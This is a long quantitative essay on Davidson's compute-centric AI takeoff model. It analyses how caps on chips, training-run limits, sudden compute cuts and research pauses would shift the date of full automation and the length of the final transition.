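Without AI automation, software improves at 31% a year after wake-up, or 0.135 OOMs. Suppose the cap begins at the 20% milestone and developers cross 1 of the gap's 4 OOMs by raising the training share. Software then has to supply the other 3:

(4 − 1) / 0.135 = 22 years

instead of 7.5. If the share has already reached its ceiling, takeoff lasts about 30 years.

Even 22 years is probably too short. Software improves at 31% a year only while research spending grows at 25% a year. After 22 years at that pace, spending would be about 250 times higher. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI software research costs roughly $10–20 billion a year. Multiplying that by 250 gives $2.5–5 trillion, more than the roughly $2 trillion the world spends each year on all research.

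Automation shortens the transition a great deal. Davidson's slides have a gap of 3.5 OOMs and software improving by 0.8 OOMs a year once AI does much of the research:

3.5 / 0.8 = 4.4 years

compared with 2.7 years without a cap. If the cap also halved software progress, takeoff would last 8.8 years. Both figures assume that developers can't raise the training share any further, and they fall if the share keeps adding 0.2 OOMs a year:

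| Software progress under the cap | Training share at its ceiling | Training share still rising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 OOMs a year | 4.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.4 OOMs a year | 8.8 years | 5.8 years |

(By coincidence, 0.8 OOMs a year is also the average speed of the best-guess run, but there it covers spending, hardware and software together. If software supplies about 60% of that growth, as in the slides, it would need about eight years to cross 4 OOMs alone, instead of the run's five.)

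With the share at its ceiling, then, the cap adds either less than two years or more than six, depending on what happens to software. The feedback calculation from the spending and hardware freezes gives a rough idea of the damage. In the slides' baseline, world spending and better hardware add about 0.3 OOMs a year to physical compute. If AI does half of all software research and the returns are 1.25, losing this growth slows software by

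1.25 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.19 OOMs a year

If the feedback took full effect, the loss would reach 0.5 OOMs a year. Software would then progress at 0.3 to 0.6 OOMs a year, and takeoff would last 6 to 12 years. Halving software progress is therefore a mid-range assumption, even without counting the chips researchers need for experiments.

### How much software research needs chips

Once AIs do all the software research, software keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if r, the returns to that research, is above 1. If r is below 1 and compute grows at a steady rate, software settles into steady growth too:

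g(software) = r / (1 − r) × g(physical compute)

Each doubling of compute eventually brings one doubling of software if r is 0.5, and four if r is 0.8. Under a cap on chip supply, this software growth slows toward zero.

Davidson's best guess of 1.25 is close enough to 1 that it matters how he derived it. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, halved every 16 months, so algorithms improved at about 52% a year. He divided this by 20%, the growth rate of research spending on computer vision, and got about 2.5. He then halved the result because researchers get quick feedback on a standard image test and wouldn't get it on a kind of AI that nobody has built.

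Each step could have been done differently. In the same data, growth in research spending was 36% for language processing and 42% for work on graphs. Using 42% would give an r of about 0.6, and he acknowledges that he would probably have chosen a lower r if he had started from that figure. But several other benchmarks showed progress at least as fast as AlexNet's. In the Monte Carlo runs, r ranges from 0.8 to 5, and he estimates that an r of 2.5 would bring full automation forward by about three years.

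Researchers' compute also grew rapidly between 2012 and 2020, so the estimate probably attributes to their work some progress that came from running more and larger experiments. Under a cap, the contribution from experiments would stop growing.

#### The case for acceleration without new chips

Davidson nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that software progress could accelerate by itself once AI can do every cognitive task. The *Takeoff speeds report* starts with a deliberately small training run of 1e32 FLOP over four months, which requires chips that perform about 1e25 FLOP a second. If a tenth of those chips then run AI researchers that each need 1e16 FLOP a second, they can run 100 million researchers without anyone making another chip.

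Each might also be worth about 60 human researchers. He multiplies 10 for thinking faster, 3 for not needing sleep or leisure, and 2 for better motivation. He expects AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, even if experiments or months-long training runs slow progress somewhat.

His model, however, lowers r by an equal amount for every OOM of progress, until r reaches zero at a physical limit. If the best possible algorithms are 10 OOMs better than those of 2022, r falls from 1.25 to 1 after only 2 OOMs. The best-guess run would make that much progress by about the time it reached the 20% milestone. Software could accelerate by itself after that only if the limit were further away or r started higher.

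#### Experiments

The model represents experiments by assigning a fixed share of software research tasks to physical compute. Better algorithms don't increase this input, because it is measured in physical FLOP. However, one footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* states that the simulation leaves out experiment bottlenecks, so it is worth checking the code before trusting a capped run.

The effect depends on how easily research labour can replace experiments. A standard equation for this is

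research input = [a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × W^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where X is experiment compute and W is the combined work of human and AI researchers, both measured relative to their starting levels. The weight of experiments is a, and ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. As ρ approaches 0, the equation becomes X^a × W^(1−a). Extra researchers then always help, though by less than in proportion, and software can accelerate on fixed chips if r × (1 − a) is above 1. With an r of 1.25, this requires experiments to have a weight below one fifth.

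If ρ is negative and experiment compute is fixed, research input can rise at most a^(1/ρ)-fold, even with unlimited researchers, so no value of r can keep software accelerating forever.

The 4.4-year takeoff would require a ceiling high enough for annual research to average about 570 times its starting level, if research spending has been growing at 25% a year. At that growth rate, past research equals four years of current effort. Improving software by 3.5 OOMs with an r of 1.25 requires about 630 times as much cumulative research, or some 2,500 years of current effort to be done in 4.4 years. Without the cap, software has to improve by only about 2.2 OOMs in 2.7 years, so annual research has to average less than 80 times its starting level.

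The next table gives experiments a weight of 0.3, borrowed from the role of equipment in hardware research, and assumes that research jumps to its ceiling on the first day:

| ρ | Ceiling on research input | Shortest time to gain 3.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 410 times | 6 years |
| −0.26 | 100 times | 25 years |
| −0.5 | 11 times | 230 years |

A ceiling of 100 matches Davidson's guess for hardware research with unlimited AI workers and no new equipment, and a ρ of −0.5 is his best guess for tasks in the wider economy. He didn't mean either value for software research, and the results are extremely sensitive to the parameters. For example, with a ρ of −0.5, lowering the weight of experiments from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 11 to 100. Developers could also move chips from other uses into experiments. Still, the 4.4-year figure seems to overstate how fast software could advance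 under a cap.

In the playground's best-guess run, software rises almost vertically just before full automation. Physical compute is also growing very quickly then, so the curve isn't evidence that software could rise as fast on a fixed stock of chips.

#### Newer arguments

More recent work focuses on how much extra compute would add to AI progress, rather than on whether AI can speed up software research. The argument for a small effect is based on compute growth's current share of AI progress, which is roughly half, or half a year's worth each year. If AI researchers were producing four years of progress per year on a fixed stock of chips, the usual growth in compute would raise this only to four and a half. On this view, capping the chip supply would leave most of an acceleration intact.

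This leaves out compute's contribution to software research. If r is 0.5, compute growth brings equal growth in software, so each year of the cap delays progress by a full year rather than half a year. The effect could be even larger. By one 2025 estimate, ten times as much training compute would speed up software progress about fourfold. Others expect AI progress after full research automation to be almost proportional to compute, with ten times as much compute making progress about eight times faster.

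These positions are closer than they seem, because a cap can slow an acceleration without changing how much progress it produces in total. Suppose software progress accelerates until r falls below 1 and then slows. With more chips, software might make the same ten years' worth of progress in six months instead of twelve, then slow down at nearly the same point.

Researchers can try to get around the experiment bottleneck. Algorithms that train a given model with less compute also reduce the compute needed for experiments on that model, and a large AI workforce could plan each experiment more carefully. A cap even helps in one respect, because it stops the largest training run from growing in physical compute. A fixed stock of chips can then keep running the same number of experiments at, say, a hundredth of that run's size. Without the cap, developers need ever more compute to do that.

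The opposing argument is that some results appear only at large scale, and more thinking cannot replace a test that takes thousands of chips for a month. In the AI Futures Model, a more recent simulation of AI speeding up its own development, experiment compute limits research so tightly during takeoff that the number of researchers hardly matters. Its builders set the strength of this effect by polling AI researchers, which is better than pure guesswork, but those researchers have never worked under the conditions they were asked about.

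### Compute for running the AIs

A cap also limits the compute available to run the AIs that full automation requires. This hardly matters in the best-guess run, where the world has enough compute to run about 10 trillion AIs by the time it can train one able to do every cognitive task. A comment on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a LessWrong page about Davidson's work, implies the same number, since at the model's default settings training such an AI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running it for a human working year.

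A cap delays the training run, but the surplus is about the same size when the run happens. Better software reduces the compute needed both to train and to run an AI, so by the time it makes a 1e36 run possible, it has usually made it possible to run trillions of AIs as well.

However, some algorithms reduce the compute needed for training without reducing the compute needed to run the finished AI. This matters more under the cap because all further progress has to come from software. If 3 OOMs of software progress helped only with training, there would be 10 billion AIs instead of 10 trillion, which is not much more than the world's population.

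Runtime compute is a more serious limit if AI is easy to train, because the world then reaches the training requirement with far less compute in total. Scaling down Davidson's figure of 10 trillion in proportion gives:

| Training requirement | AIs the world could run at that point |
|---|---|
| 1e36 FLOP (best guess) | 10 trillion |
| 1e32 FLOP (later re-run) | 1 billion |
| 3e29 FLOP (Kokotajlo's setting) | 3 million |

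The smaller numbers are probably too low, since an AI that takes less compute to train may also take less to run. But 3 million AIs can't replace several billion workers. Reaching 3 billion would require another 3 OOMs of effective compute. That would take 2.7 years at 1.1 OOMs a year, the slides' combined pace for software, hardware and world spending, or 3.8 years at 0.8 OOMs a year from software alone. In Kokotajlo's setting, a cap could delay full automation even if it began after developers had trained an AI able to do everything.

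Automating software research requires far fewer AIs than automating the whole economy. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, a lack of runtime compute would delay the automation of software research only if the training requirement were extremely low. AI could therefore take over the research that raises effective compute long before there were enough chips to automate the rest of the economy.

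#### Thinking for longer

Developers can also use spare runtime compute to let an AI think for longer, which makes up for a smaller training run. In Davidson's example, the training run is ten times too small, and developers offset this by letting the AI think for 100 times as long.

In another of his examples, developers stop at a training run of 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement. They then give the resulting AI enough runtime compute for 100 billion fully capable AIs, and perhaps get the output of 1 billion. Making up for a training shortfall of 2 OOMs therefore takes 2 OOMs of runtime compute, which is a better ratio than in the first example, where a shortfall of 1 OOM takes 2. Both examples are illustrative. The *Takeoff speeds report* predicts that software research will benefit most from this trade-off, because so few people work in it that the surplus of runtime compute is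 enormous.

The five years that longer thinking saves in the published best-guess run are without a cap. Under a cap, each of the 1 to 3 OOMs that it might take off the training run is worth more time:

| | Time saved per OOM |
|---|---|
| No cap, 1.3 OOMs a year | 9 months |
| Cap, software at 0.8 | 15 months |
| Cap, software at 0.4 | 30 months |

Suppose longer thinking narrows the gap from 3.5 OOMs to 1.5. If software keeps improving by 0.8 OOMs a year, takeoff lasts 1.2 years without the cap and 1.9 years with it. The cap adds about eight months, compared with 20 months if the gap stays at 3.5 OOMs. If software progress is halved, the cap adds 2.6 years instead of 6.1. Longer thinking would reduce the delay by less if it also brought the 20% milestone forward, because the gap would then shrink by less.

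Letting each AI think for longer is harder under a cap on chip supply than under a limit on training runs, because developers have to choose between that and running more AIs. In baselines where AI is easy to train, they may have no compute to spare.

### A sudden tenfold cut

The cap described so far holds compute constant. Compute might also fall sharply, if a harsher policy switched off nine tenths of the world's AI chips or a company lost most of its data centres. The Full Takeoff Model handles such a fall badly because it multiplies the compute used to build an AI by the current quality of software, as though all past compute had used today's algorithms.

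A small example shows the trouble. A developer has put 100 units of compute into its best AI and is adding 100 a year. Software starts at 1 and doubles over the next year. Then the developer loses 90% of its chips and can add only 10 units a year. There are three ways to do the accounting:

| Method | Effective compute just after the cut | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Cut past compute tenfold as well | 10 | 40 |
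| Keep past compute and apply new software to all of it | 100 | 220 |
| Apply new software only to new compute | 100 | 114 |

The first method overstates the slowdown because it removes an AI that the developer still has, which could keep helping with research without being retrained from scratch. The second understates the slowdown because it makes the old AI more capable without further training, so losing nine tenths of the chips barely seems to matter. Raising the training requirement tenfold in the playground, the shortcut for simulating smaller training runs, amounts to the first method, so it overstates the effect of an abrupt cut.

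A 2026 analysis that modified the AI Futures Model uses the third method. Its equation is

dE/dt = T × S

where E is the effective compute accumulated in the best AI, T is the physical compute going into training each year, and S is the current efficiency of software. An improvement in S makes future training more valuable but does nothing for training that has already happened.

The speed of progress, g, is the growth rate of E, which equals T × S / E. A tenfold cut in T makes g ten times smaller at once. After that,

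dg/dt = g × (h − g)

where h is the growth rate of T × S. If T stays at its new level, h is just the growth rate of software. As long as software grows faster than E, progress speeds up again, until the two grow at the same rate.

The recovery is incomplete, because the developer now has less compute for research. It also needs better software than before to reach any given level of capability, and by then the easier discoveries are gone. If research effort falls m-fold after a tenfold cut, the analysis leads to a formula that becomes, in terms of Davidson's r,

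slowdown = m^(r/(1+r)) × 10^(1/(1+r))

With very low returns to software research, the slowdown approaches the full factor of 10. With very high returns, it approaches m. For an r of 1.25, the formula gives:

| Fall in research effort | Slowdown in AI progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 times |
| 2-fold | 4.1 times |
| 4-fold | 6.0 times |
| 10-fold | 10 times |

Even if research continued as before, progress would be almost three times slower, because putting new ideas into an AI takes training compute.

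The simulations sampled the AI Futures Model's own range of inputs. In the median case, a tenfold cut made progress about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The timing of the cut made little difference. With the other inputs at their median values, the slowdown ranged from 5.2 to about 6 across levels of capability, and a cut two years before AI could automate coding gave a median of about 5. Most of the uncertainty came from the current pace of software progress.

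That sixfold slowdown comes from holding compute at a tenth of its existing level rather than at its existing level, so it adds to any delay the cap itself causes. If it applied to the 4.4-year takeoff under a cap, the transition would last about 26 years, with a range from 15 to 35. Combining two different models like this gives only a rough idea of scale, but it suggests that suddenly losing most chips would slow the transition far more than halting growth in their supply.

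The estimate assumes that the developer cuts experiments, AI researchers and training runs by the same factor, although moving the remaining chips to where they are most useful might reduce the slowdown. It also assumes that research effort responds to compute in the same proportion over the whole tenfold range, which is less certain for a cut made today, when human researchers still matter more. Finally, the equation treats AI development as one continuous training run. A new design sometimes requires training from scratch, which takes ten times as long with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown could be somewhat larger.

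The choice of accounting method matters much less for a cap that only stops growth. When T stops growing in the slides' baseline, progress under the third method slows gradually from 1.3 to 0.8 OOMs a year instead of dropping immediately. Developers gain about 0.2 OOMs in the meantime, and takeoff lasts 4.1 years rather than 4.4.

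## Whether restrictions lengthen or shorten the final transition

A restriction can delay full automation by years without changing the length of the final transition. It can also make the transition longer or, in some cases, shorter. The effect on its length depends mostly on whether the restriction still slows growth after AI reaches the 20% milestone. Figures in this section were calculated by hand unless labelled as published.

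### The answer for each form of restriction

It helps to begin with a simplification: the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. Let x be the effective compute of the largest training run, counted in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and v(x) the speed at which it grows, in OOMs a year. Each small step dx takes dx / v(x) years, and takeoff length is the sum of these steps between the two milestones. With the best-guess thresholds of 1e32 and 1e36 FLOP,

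takeoff length = ∫ dx / v(x), from x = 32 to x = 36

The calendar date doesn't appear in this formula, so it makes no difference when x reaches 32. Suppose a level cut shrinks the largest run from 1e30 FLOP to 1e29. Developers need 2.5 years to regain that OOM at 0.4 OOMs a year, and then they pass through the same stages at the same speeds as before. Both milestones come 2.5 years later, and takeoff length stays the same.

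If the same cut comes during takeoff, the 20% milestone is already in the past, and the whole delay lengthens the transition.

A growth cut lowers v(x). If it removes s from a speed of v throughout takeoff, the transition becomes v / (v − s) times as long. Removing a quarter of the growth makes it a third longer, and removing half doubles it. A growth cut that starts years before takeoff also delays the 20% milestone, often by more than it lengthens takeoff. If the cut ends before the milestone and developers don't catch up, only a shortfall in level remains, and takeoff has its usual length.

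A ceiling acts like a growth cut for as long as it binds. The training share is a partial exception because it would stop rising anyway. Suppose a government lowers the ceiling on the share from 10% to 1%. If developers would have reached 10% before the 20% milestone, the lower ceiling is equivalent to a level cut of 1 OOM and delays both milestones equally. If the share would still have been rising during takeoff, the lower ceiling removes some of the growth that would have shortened the transition.

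| Restriction | 20% milestone | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|
| Level cut before the milestone | Later | About the same |
| Level cut during takeoff | Unchanged | Longer |
| Growth cut or ceiling that binds throughout takeoff | Later if it starts early | Longer |
| Growth cut that ends before the milestone, with no catching up | Later | About the same |
| Limit on the training share that ends as takeoff starts | Later | Shorter, if the share then rises fast enough |

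How much a cap on chips lengthens the transition depends on how fast software can improve without new ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that there is a good chance compute shortages wouldn't slow AI-driven software progress until its late stages, because thinking can replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest. If so, a cap would still remove the growth that comes directly from chips, but software progress would keep most of its speed, and the transition would lengthen by much less than the pessimistic calculations for a cap imply.

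The answer also depends on the starting point. AI may be able to automate research before it can automate most other work, and Davidson published separate takeoff lengths for research tasks. The median time from automating 20% of the tasks in hardware and software research to automating all of them is 4.3 years, compared with 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy. If a level cut comes after AI has automated 20% of research tasks but before it has automated 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it lengthens the research transition by the full delay and leaves the economy-wide transition unchanged.

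A restriction could also lengthen takeoff in the model without giving the public much more warning. Davidson expects the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy and AI being able to kill everyone to be many years shorter than the model predicts. AI might even be able to kill everyone before it adds that much, because companies take time to adopt new systems.

### Cutting chips and cutting training runs

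The simple formula treats all level cuts alike, but a cut in the world's chips and a cut in the largest training run affect the transition slightly differently. They lead to different numbers of AI researchers that the world can run by the time it reaches the 20% milestone.

Suppose a tenfold cut in compute comes before the milestone and the world needs 2.5 years to make it up. Human software research grows at 25% a year, so it is 1.87 times larger by the end of the delay. Cumulative research has grown by the same factor, and so has the work needed for each further doubling of software. The two effects cancel out, so human researchers would take as long to double software as they would have without the delay.

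They don't cancel out for AI researchers. If the policy cut all chips tenfold, the world can run just as many AIs at the milestone as it could have in the baseline, and those AIs face harder problems. If the policy cut only training runs, the world's total effective compute went on growing for 2.5 years and can now run ten times as many AIs. The simplified equation for software research, L^(1−f) × C^f, gives the speed of software progress relative to the baseline when AI is equally capable:

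| Fraction of research automated | Chips cut tenfold | Training runs cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 0.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 80% | 0.6 times | 3.8 times |

A level cut in chips probably makes the final transition a little longer, while a cut in training runs alone probably makes it shorter. The table overstates the gains in the last column because it leaves out bottlenecks and the penalty for doing research in parallel, and because the advantage shrinks as the extra research uses up the easier discoveries. For the middle column, a shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress further.

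Hardware research can also shorten the transition if it continues during a delay. Because hardware progress lags behind research spending, FLOP per dollar grows at 44% a year five years after wake-up and at 55% after eight. If a limit on training runs moves the 20% milestone from the fifth year to the eighth, takeoff starts with faster hardware progress and, without AI automation, lasts about 5.9 years instead of 6.4.

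This works only if the restriction begins after wake-up, since an earlier one would postpone the surge in research spending too.

### A limit that ends as takeoff begins

A temporary limit on the training share can shorten the transition by much more. While the limit is in force, developers can't devote a larger fraction of the world's chips to one run. If it ends just as AI reaches the 20% milestone, they start takeoff with more room to scale up than they would have had without the limit.

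Without AI automation, takeoff lasts 7.5 years if developers have 1 OOM of room left. Suppose a limit has left them with 2 OOMs, and the share rises by about 0.3 OOMs a year once the limit ends. The share is then still rising when takeoff finishes, so both sources of growth contribute throughout:

4 / (0.4 + 0.31) = 5.6 years

The figure of 0.31 corresponds to the 72% growth rate in Davidson's summary. The conflicting "3X per year" would be 0.48 OOMs. The lower number fits Davidson's totals, since the largest run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and by about 0.4 afterwards.

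The next table shows how takeoff length without automation depends on the room available and on how fast developers can use it. The two faster rates come from the full *Takeoff speeds report*.

| Room to raise the share | Share grows at 72% a year | At 110% | A hundredfold in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1 OOM | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 OOMs | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
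| 3 OOMs | 5.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

A limit of this kind shortens the final transition but does little to delay full automation. Holding the share 1 OOM below its usual path postpones the 20% milestone by 2.5 years, the time the other sources of growth take to supply the missing OOM. At a growth rate of 72%, takeoff is then 1.9 years shorter, so full automation comes only about seven months later. At 110%, the share catches up completely before full automation, which is then not delayed at all.

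The extra time before the milestone has some value, but AI systems are weaker then and less useful for safety research. Regulators could avoid shortening the transition by loosening the limit gradually. If they let the share rise by only 1 OOM over the whole of takeoff, the transition would last 7.5 years again and the full 2.5-year delay would remain.

AI automation makes it less likely that restrictions shorten the final transition. Davidson's slides use a gap of 3.5 OOMs, with software, hardware and world spending together supplying 1.1 OOMs a year. If a rising share adds another 0.31 OOMs a year, takeoff lasts about 2.5 years whether developers start with 1 OOM of room to raise it or 2, because the transition ends before they have used the first. The extra room matters only if they can raise the share much faster. At a hundredfold a year, going from 1 OOM of room to 2 shortens takeoff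 from 2.3 years to 1.4.

The danger from lifting a limit therefore depends on how quickly developers could move existing chips into one enormous run. Spreading a run over so many chips is difficult engineering, and developers who had spent years under a limit would have had no practice with runs above it. But they wouldn't need to wait for factories to make more chips, since the chips would already be in data centres doing other work.

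Under a limit set in FLOP, the gap between the largest permitted run and what the world's chips could support widens over time, because the world's physical compute keeps growing by about 0.2 OOMs a year after wake-up. If a law keeps the largest run at a fixed size for five years, the gap widens by 1 OOM.

Raising the share early has the opposite effect. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that scaling up training runs before AI becomes very capable would rule out a sudden jump later. Davidson doesn't conclude that developers should do this, because larger runs now might also cause wake-up and bring full automation forward by many years.

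A cut in chips can use up the room in the same way. Suppose developers would have started takeoff with 2 OOMs of room, but a government removes 90% of the chips a few years earlier. Developers could put ten times the share of the remaining chips into their largest run and reach the 20% milestone almost on time, but they would then have only 1 OOM of room left. Takeoff without automation would last 7.5 years instead of 5 or 5.6. Almost all of the delay would fall within the final transition, even though the cut came before it.

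### The two-for-three trade-off

When Davidson narrowed the effective FLOP gap while holding the training requirement fixed, takeoff became two years shorter and full automation came three years later. This changed how hard the tasks are for AI, which no policy on compute can do. The result therefore doesn't imply that a policy that delays full automation by three years must also shorten the transition by two.

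The trade-off follows from the speeds on either side of the 20% milestone. Narrowing the gap by 1 OOM, from 4 to 3, moves the milestone from 1e32 FLOP to 1e33. The world still has to cover the OOM between them, but now does so before takeoff, when AI contributes less to research. If the speed is h with little help from AI and a during takeoff, then

- takeoff gets shorter by 1/a years
- the 20% milestone comes 1/h years later
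- full automation comes 1/h − 1/a years later

Dividing the delay to full automation by the reduction in takeoff length gives a/h − 1. Davidson finds that automation speeds up crossing the gap by about 2.5 times in the best-guess simulation. The ratio is therefore 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, or three years of delay for every two years cut from takeoff. This rough calculation assumes constant speeds, but it reproduces the published trade-off.

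A level cut before takeoff leaves the gap, a and h unchanged but adds an order of magnitude to the distance before the 20% milestone. A growth cut lowers a and h, which delays the milestone and lengthens takeoff. The policy most like a narrower gap would be a ban on using AI in research until it reached some level of ability. Even that ban wouldn't change the definition of the milestone, and it would slow the transition if it lasted into takeoff.

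An unsigned review of Davidson's work, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, says that the link between a narrow gap and a later date recurs and is counter-intuitive. The reviewer recommends pointing it out wherever the model's "aggressive" and "conservative" settings appear. The same warning applies to anyone who uses those settings to represent a restriction, because a run with a narrow gap may look like a successful delay followed by a dangerously fast transition, even though the run includes no restriction.

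The relationship reverses if the training requirement varies as well. When AI is easier to build, it tends to arrive sooner and have a shorter takeoff. Early arrival therefore usually goes with a fast takeoff across Davidson's Monte Carlo runs, but that correlation doesn't describe the effect of a restriction either.

### Which inputs matter most for takeoff length

When Davidson moved one input at a time from its conservative value to its aggressive one, these seven had the largest effect on takeoff length:

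| Rank | Input | How it affects takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | Limits how wide the gap can be and affects how much room the training share has left |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | Sets the distance to cover |
| 3 | Penalty for parallel research | Decides how much progress a surge of AI researchers produces |
| 4 | Returns to software research | Decides how much better algorithms get for a given amount of research |
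| 5 | How much easier research is to automate than other work | Decides how much AI already contributes when takeoff starts |
| 6 | How strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research | Limits the gain from partial automation |
| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace training | Reduces the training run needed for full automation |

Several of the seven parameters describe what happens when AI joins the research workforce, and none is a growth rate for spending or hardware. With Davidson's rough best guess for the parallel penalty, for example, ten times as many researchers make only about 4.6 times as much progress. If research is easier to automate than other work, AI might already do 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of tasks in the economy.

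The ranking is some evidence that modest changes in spending growth won't affect the length of the transition much, which fits the small effect of faster chip spending in the later re-run. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate restrictions, because an input's rank depends partly on how uncertain Davidson was about it. He thought the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 OOMs, but his range for growth in world spending was only about 10% to 40%, and a freeze would be well outside that range.

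Another weakness is that the test changes one input at a time, whereas a serious restriction might stop growth in both chip numbers and chip quality. Without automation, freezing world spending alone adds 2.5 years to takeoff, and freezing FLOP per dollar alone adds about 5.3. Freezing both adds nearly 15 years, more than the 7.8-year sum of the separate effects, because each freeze removes growth that would have partly offset the other.

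The results also depend on the values of the other inputs. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that varying one input while holding the rest at their defaults can mislead if that input has an unusually large or small effect there. For example, cutting spending growth by 0.1 OOMs a year adds ten months per OOM when total growth is 0.4 OOMs a year, but only about three weeks when it is 1.3. Spending growth looks unimportant in the best-guess run because automation is strong there, but it might matter much more in a run with weak automation.

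The reviewer suggests averaging each input's effect over many settings of the others, testing inputs in pairs, and calculating correlations across the Monte Carlo runs. Any of these would be more informative about restrictions than the published ranking.

### Could a pause make the transition faster?

In the debate over whether to pause AI development, one participant built a small model in which pausing research backfires. Capability in the model is the sum of three logarithms, for investment in training, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each has a fixed pool of possible improvements, or "overhang". Developers draw slowly on all three pools until capability reaches 36, equivalent to a training run of 1e36 FLOP. An explosive takeoff then begins, and they use up what remains far more quickly.

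Takeoff here begins when AI can do almost all cognitive work, for instance more than 90%, and the result of interest is the peak speed of progress afterwards. The final transition in the Full Takeoff Model is instead the time between 20% and 100% automation. A policy could lengthen that transition and still make the later peak faster.

The central argument is that takeoff always starts at the same total number of OOMs used across the pools. If developers have used 1 OOM less of the software pool by then, they must have used 1 OOM more of the others. Pausing algorithmic research while spending and hardware continue to grow therefore leaves many software improvements undiscovered when AI takes over the research. Software matters most in the model because it is the largest pool and the one AI can use up fastest.

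More investment adds to the effect. With a training budget 100 times larger, a developer can train a model about ten times larger on ten times as much data. If training takes equally long, the computer used for it can then run ten times as many copies of the finished AI. The takeoff model assumes that research output grows only with the square root of the number of copies, so the larger budget makes software progress about 3.2 times faster.

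In the published runs, using up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff raises the peak speed:

| | Baseline | Faster early investment |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra AI copies | 25.5 OOMs a year | 28 OOMs a year |
| With the extra AI copies | 24 OOMs a year | 52 OOMs a year |

The absolute numbers mean very little, because the modeller chose some parameters arbitrarily and tuned others so that takeoff would start around 2040. The result also depends on timing. If investment would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway, spending more in the early years doesn't change the peak.

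Davidson's rule for software research supports the basic mechanism. With returns of 1.25, accumulated research must grow by a factor of 10^(1/1.25), or about 6.3, for software to improve by 1 OOM. If a research pause leaves software 1 OOM behind and extra chips make up the difference, the world can run as many AIs as in the baseline when they take over the research. But accumulated research would be about a sixth as large, so the AIs' first doubling of software would take about a sixth as long.

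By the same reasoning, restricting compute should have the opposite effect. If chips are scarce and research continues, any given capability is reached with better software and less hardware. Fewer easy discoveries remain at that point, so progress should be slower at its peak. The model therefore counts against stopping algorithmic research while chips accumulate, and it gives some support to lasting limits on compute. Limiting only training runs is less reassuring, because unused chips can accumulate and developers could use them later.

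The modeller also tried a version of the experiment in the playground, raising the growth rate of compute spending both before and after wake-up. Peak speed rose, as the small model had predicted. But this doesn't isolate the effect of unused software improvements, because faster spending growth during takeoff would raise the peak even if they had no effect. A cleaner test would raise spending growth only before takeoff, then return it to baseline.

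The fixed investment pool is another problem. The world's stock of AI chips keeps growing, and so does the largest training run that developers could suddenly afford. Spending early leaves less time for that potential jump to grow, which weakens the case that early investment makes takeoff faster. The small model also includes only some of the limits on AI researchers and omits the safety work that people could do during a pause.

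All of these speeds apply only if developers go as fast as they can. If governments could still enforce a limit once AIs were doing most of the research, a large stock of unused improvements would raise the technically possible speed, but the limit would determine how fast developers actually went.

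## How far the delay figures can be trusted

An error that shifts the date of full automation equally with and without a restriction does not change the delay. The errors that matter are in how much AI progress depends on compute, or in how fast developers make up for lost compute. Figures below without a named source come from hand calculations, not runs of the model.

### Simplifications in the model

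| What the model assumes | How this makes a restriction look |
|---|---|
| Investment follows fixed rules | Usually stronger than it is |
| Data never runs short | Stronger, unless developers use compute to make data |
| Organisations deploy AI without delay | Weaker |
| Capability rises smoothly with effective compute | Stronger if the last step is a new algorithm, weaker if it is a matter of scale |

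In the model, investors don't react to a restriction. If a cap made chips scarce, real developers would have a reason to move money into better algorithms, which would make up part of the loss. A harsh restriction could have the opposite effect, because a company that can't buy chips may also stop hiring researchers. Davidson gives no numerical correction for either effect.

Construction times complicate this further. Epoch AI cites data centres of a gigawatt or more that take two to five years to build, and estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. A limit on chips causes no delay if the chips would have waited for a building anyway. But the same construction times would slow the recovery after a temporary limit. The model would miss this effect if the user simply let spending start growing again.

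The model leaves out data. Suppose the supply of good data allows only 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress a year. A restriction that lowered the growth of effective compute from 0.8 OOMs a year to 0.6 would then cause no delay, but the model would show a takeoff a third longer. Davidson points out that, unlike hardware and software, the amount of high-quality data isn't already doubling every one to three years. If developers can use AI to generate good data, though, cutting compute also cuts the supply of data, and the model understates the delay.

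In the model, companies and laboratories also start using AI as soon as it is good enough, and workers move immediately to other tasks. In reality both take time, so AI would contribute less to research at each stage and the world would take longer to recover from a loss. Davidson expects these lags, together with data gathering, to make takeoff about 30% longer than in the Monte Carlo results. He doesn't expect long lags in AI research or chip production, where there are no customers to win over and fewer regulations to satisfy.

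His 30% is an increase in takeoff length, and the effect on a delay can be larger. In the baseline from his slides, it lowers the average speed from 1.3 OOMs a year to 1.0, so regaining a lost OOM takes 12 months instead of nine. If the lags slow only software and hardware, and growth in spending still adds 0.3 OOMs a year, stopping that growth lengthens takeoff by 1.5 years instead of 0.8. The 30% covers ordinary testing and gradual release but not an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution, so a user can apply it to the baseline without counting the restriction twice.

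*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the unsigned review of his work, objects to his partial workaround for deployment lags, which is to assume a narrower effective FLOP gap. However narrow the gap, growth can't run away unless the time between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. The reviewer therefore wants the lags included in the model itself. Including them matters most for delays late in takeoff, which look short because simulated progress is so fast by then.

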